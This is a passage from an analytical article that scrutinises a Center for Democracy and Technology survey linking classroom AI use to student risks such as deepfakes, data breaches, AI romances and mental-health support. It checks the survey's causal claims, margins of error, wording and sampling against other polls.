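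The other two recommendations were to enforce existing privacy and civil rights laws and to make companies more open about the AI in their school products. Givens supported the second with a separate CDT review of more than 100 such products, which found that companies disclosed little, particularly about how they had tested the products.

Others have since asked for much more. In April 2026, Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) called for a five-year halt to all student-facing generative AI from preschool through grade 12. In September, New York City's public schools barred students through eighth grade from using generative AI for the 2026–27 school year, ABC News reported. Rubin also mentions a ban in Los Angeles and says parent groups pushed for both bans. There is no clear evidence that CDT's survey influenced any of this. New York's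 ban does not cover high school students, the only students CDT polls. The city's high school students are to get AI literacy classes twice a year.

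## Do the data show that AI use in schools harms students?

CDT describes the link between classroom AI and these risks in two ways. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird and colleagues write that AI use in education "is correlated with heightened risks to students," meaning that the two tend to occur together. In its press release, CDT wrote that AI in the classroom "is also having negative effects on students," which is a causal claim and implies that a school could expect fewer of these effects if it cut back on AI.

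Laird used causal language when she told Government Technology that as AI use in schools grows, "you're seeing that affect real-life relationships." In WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, an NPR story, she described the same results as correlations.

### The case for a causal link

Nearly all the rates rise with each tier of AI use in CDT's separate polls of teachers and students. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response pattern and count it as one sign of a real effect. For example, heavier smokers get more lung cancer.

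School AI could also plausibly cause harm. Laird, a former data privacy officer for the District of Columbia's education agency, told WBHM that the more data schools share with AI systems, the greater their risk of a breach. Schools also give students access to chatbots, which some then use for personal conversations. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, found that 44% of AI users aged 9 to 17 use it on a school computer or tablet. Students who get used to asking a chatbot about schoolwork may also later ask it about personal problems, such as a breakup.

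But the gap isn't largest for the risk that school AI use could most directly cause. Sharing data with AI companies could lead straight to a breach, yet breaches show the smallest gap of the four risks. Deepfakes show the largest, and students don't need school software to make one. In Common Sense Media's survey, 78% of young users access AI on a device of their own, so most don't depend on the school for it.

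### Could the gaps be due to chance?

For two random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two percentages is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. CDT's samples are not random, so the formula gives only a rough guide.

For romantic relationships with AI, the shares are 32% of the 337 students in the highest tier and 9% of the 338 in the lowest. The gap is 23 percentage points, plus or minus about 6, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

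For data breaches, the shares are 28% of 226 teachers and 18% of 259. That 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the true difference could be under 3 points or over 17. Weighting usually widens the margin. If weighting made the samples only as informative as random samples half their size, the margin would grow to 10.6 points and chance could explain the whole gap.

### What else could produce them

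A gap that isn't due to chance can still have a cause other than school AI. Each respondent in these polls reported both how many ways AI is used in class and what has gone wrong, so anything that makes a person report more of both will create a link between them.

Interest in AI is one candidate. A student who follows the subject closely will recognize more of its uses in class, and will probably also hear about more deepfakes and have friends who talk to chatbots. A Pew Research Center survey found a similar pattern. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of teenagers thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, compared with 76% of those who had used chatbots for schoolwork themselves. There may have been more cheating at the chatbot users' schools, or they may just have known more about it.

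Some people also tick more boxes than others on any list. This could help explain why the highest tier has the highest figure in every *Hand in Hand* chart that splits students by tier, whether the question is about deepfakes, romance, privacy or exposure to extreme views. But a habit of saying yes can't explain why teachers in the highest tier, who reported more failures of AI, were less likely to call it more time-consuming than helpful (24%, against 38% in the lowest tier).

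School size could also create a link between AI use and deepfakes. Suppose each student has a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing in a deepfake that the whole school hears about. The chance of at least one such deepfake is about 10% in a school of 500 students and 33% in a school of 2,000. If large schools also use AI in more ways, their students will report more AI uses and more deepfakes, even if classroom AI has no effect on deepfakes. Wealth could matter in a similar way, since richer parents are more likely to say their child uses AI.

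Researchers usually account for such differences with statistical controls, which compare people who are alike in other respects, such as income or school size. Laird and colleagues report no such controls. Their methods note is a single paragraph about quotas, weights and sample sizes, and their charts compare raw percentages. CDT could run a useful check on its existing data by comparing students who use AI equally often in their personal lives but fall into different tiers.

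Changes over time don't suggest a strong effect either. Fewer students had heard of a deepfake at their school in 2025 than the year before, even though more were using AI for school. An earlier press release, *CDT Research Uncovers Widespread Use of Questionable Technologies in K-12 Schools*, reported that nearly one in four teachers said there had been a large-scale breach, about the same share as in 2025. These trends don't rule out harm from AI, because better security or more caution among students could have hidden some of it.

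### How many students have an AI partner?

The 19% of students who reported a romantic relationship with AI were answering about themselves or a friend. Any estimate of how many students have had one themselves depends on how many friends each student had in mind.

Suppose that every student answers for themselves and k friends, knows the truth about all of them, and that each person's behavior is independent of the others'. If a share p of students have had such a relationship, the chance that nobody in a group of k + 1 has is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k + 1 times. The share answering yes is everyone else:

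1 − (1 − p)^(k+1) = 0.19

With one friend, p is 10%. With five friends, it is about 3.5%.

Friends often behave alike and may keep an AI romance secret, and both would make the true share higher than the formula suggests. Rumors and jokes would make it lower. If no one said yes only because of a friend, the true share would be the full 19%.

The wording can even create a gap between tiers. Suppose 4.6% of students in every tier have had an AI romance. Then 9% of students who think of one friend will say yes, compared with 31% of those who think of seven. Those are almost exactly the figures for the lowest and highest tiers. CDT doesn't report how many friends students had in mind, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

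Many readers never saw the words "or a friend." mitú's *One in Five Teens Admit to Dating An AI Chatbot* left them out of both the headline and the account of the finding. Marketing AI Institute's *A New Survey Shows 1 in 5 Teens Are in Relationships* left them out of the headline but kept them in the text. CDT had polled only high schoolers and asked about the past school year, but both headlines made claims about the present or about teenagers in general.

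In the Senate testimony that wrongly applied the 86% figure to students' schoolwork, Mote also said that 85% of teachers used generative AI, although CDT had asked them about AI of any kind.

### Who is in the sample?

Students with an IEP or 504 plan are heavily overrepresented in the 2025 sample, at 38%. CDT may have deliberately recruited extra students with plans, as it did with Black and LGBTQ+ students in 2024. If so, it should have weighted them down to their share of the student population, but it apparently did not. Half of students with plans talk to AI at least once a week, compared with 30% of other students and 38% of students overall. An overall figure of 38% is possible only if students with plans count for about 40% of the total.

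The effect on the headline figures is probably modest. If students with plans made up 20% of the total, the share who talk to AI weekly would be 34% instead of 38%, and the share who ever do would be 65% instead of 67%.

Another reason may be that some students count informal help as a plan or don't know what a 504 plan is. But a similar share of parents, 336 of 1,011 (33%), said their child had one, so students' confusion can't be the whole explanation. Families of children with disabilities may also be more willing to take surveys about school.

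Some respondents may also be joking. In a large American study of adolescents in the 1990s, 253 students claimed on a school questionnaire to use an artificial limb, but nearly all of them turned out not to have one when interviewed later at home. *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) showed that a few such students can greatly distort comparisons between groups, because they falsely claim both to belong to a small group and to do extreme things. Adults do this too, and when the Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in online panel in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes.

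CDT mentions no checks for careless or joking answers. To see how much these could matter, suppose the true rates in all three tiers match those in the lowest, but some students say yes to everything. Those students would all land in the highest tier. It would take about 52 of them, or 5% of the sample, to raise the share of that tier who had heard of deepfake NCII from between 6% and 7% to the reported 21%. The same students would raise the tier's figure for AI romance from 9% to 23%, more than half of the gap between the lowest and highest tiers. They would raise its figure for all deepfakes only from 16% to 29%, far short of the reported 61%. Careless answers could therefore explain much of the pattern for rare behavior, but not for deepfakes in general.

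### How CDT's figures compare with other polls

A survey a few months later supports CDT's figure of 50% for schoolwork. McClain and colleagues found that 54% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Their 1,458 respondents came from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by random sampling, so the similar result is a reason to trust CDT's quota sample more.

Common Sense Media's figure is higher. It found in March 2026 that 85% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had used AI for schoolwork, which is 73% of everyone in that age group. It counted AI summaries in search results as AI, and many students see these summaries without looking for them. It also ran its survey later, when more students were using AI.

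Polls of teachers differ more. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of K-12 educators polled by Gallup had used AI tools in the previous year, compared with CDT's 85% for a year earlier. AI use among teachers is unlikely to have fallen that much. CDT left out elementary school teachers, and its list of ten uses probably raised its figure.

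The widest spread is in polls about emotional support:

| Survey | Ages | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, summer 2025 | Grades 9–12 | Student or a friend got mental health support from AI | 42% |
| McClain and colleagues, fall 2025 | 13–17 | Own use of chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND, 2025 | 12–21 | Own use of AI for help when sad, angry or nervous | 13% |
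| RAND, 2026 | Young people | Own use of chatbots for mental health advice | Nearly 20% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Own use of AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 32% |

RAND's first survey had 1,058 respondents, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *13% of youths turn to AI for mental health advice*. Its second survey put the number of young people who seek mental health advice from AI at about 8.2 million, according to The Washington Times (2026).

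Most of the difference between CDT's 42% and Pew's 12% could come from the words "or a friend." If students answered for themselves and three friends, the formula above converts 42% to about 13%. Common Sense Media did not ask about friends, but discussing a personal problem covers more than seeking emotional support. The 32% is a share of all respondents; among AI users it was 37%. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) explains that the research firm drew the sample from its own panel and invited children through their parents.

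Figures on companionship are even harder to compare. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a far higher figure than CDT's 42% for using AI as a friend or companion, even though CDT also counted use by students' friends. But Common Sense Media defined companions broadly. In a presentation of the research, Robb's examples of what people can do with them include chatting about their day and role-playing with characters from a favorite show. Both surveys also predate November 2025, when Character.AI, the most popular companion platform among teenagers, banned open-ended chat for minors.

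### Chatbots and mental health

In research published in the fall of 2026, the Jed Foundation (JED), a suicide prevention nonprofit, surveyed more than 5,500 students between October 2025 and April 2026. Those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with JED, so they are not a random sample of US students.

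A much larger Canadian study had similar findings. The University of Ottawa (uOttawa) reported that one in five of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 had used AI for emotional needs. Those who had were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. Langreo (2026), in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*, also describes some student uses of AI as "associated with" worse outcomes.

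These findings don't show whether AI use or poor mental health came first. Kayla Anderson, who led the JED research, told NPR that AI use might contribute to poor mental health or that students already in distress might be more likely to turn to AI. Common Sense Media gives the same warning about its finding that 54% of daily AI users feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who use AI less than once a month or never. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest AI use and mental health affect each other.

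Following the same people over time can help show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness, the reverse, or both. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which the study measured with a single question. People who felt less socially connected, on a broader measure, later used chatbots more, but the study found no significant effect of chatbot use on later social connection.

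These studies provide evidence about what happens after someone confides in a chatbot. CDT's claim about schools also requires that AI use in class make students more likely to confide in one, but a lonely student with a phone may do so whatever the school's AI policy.
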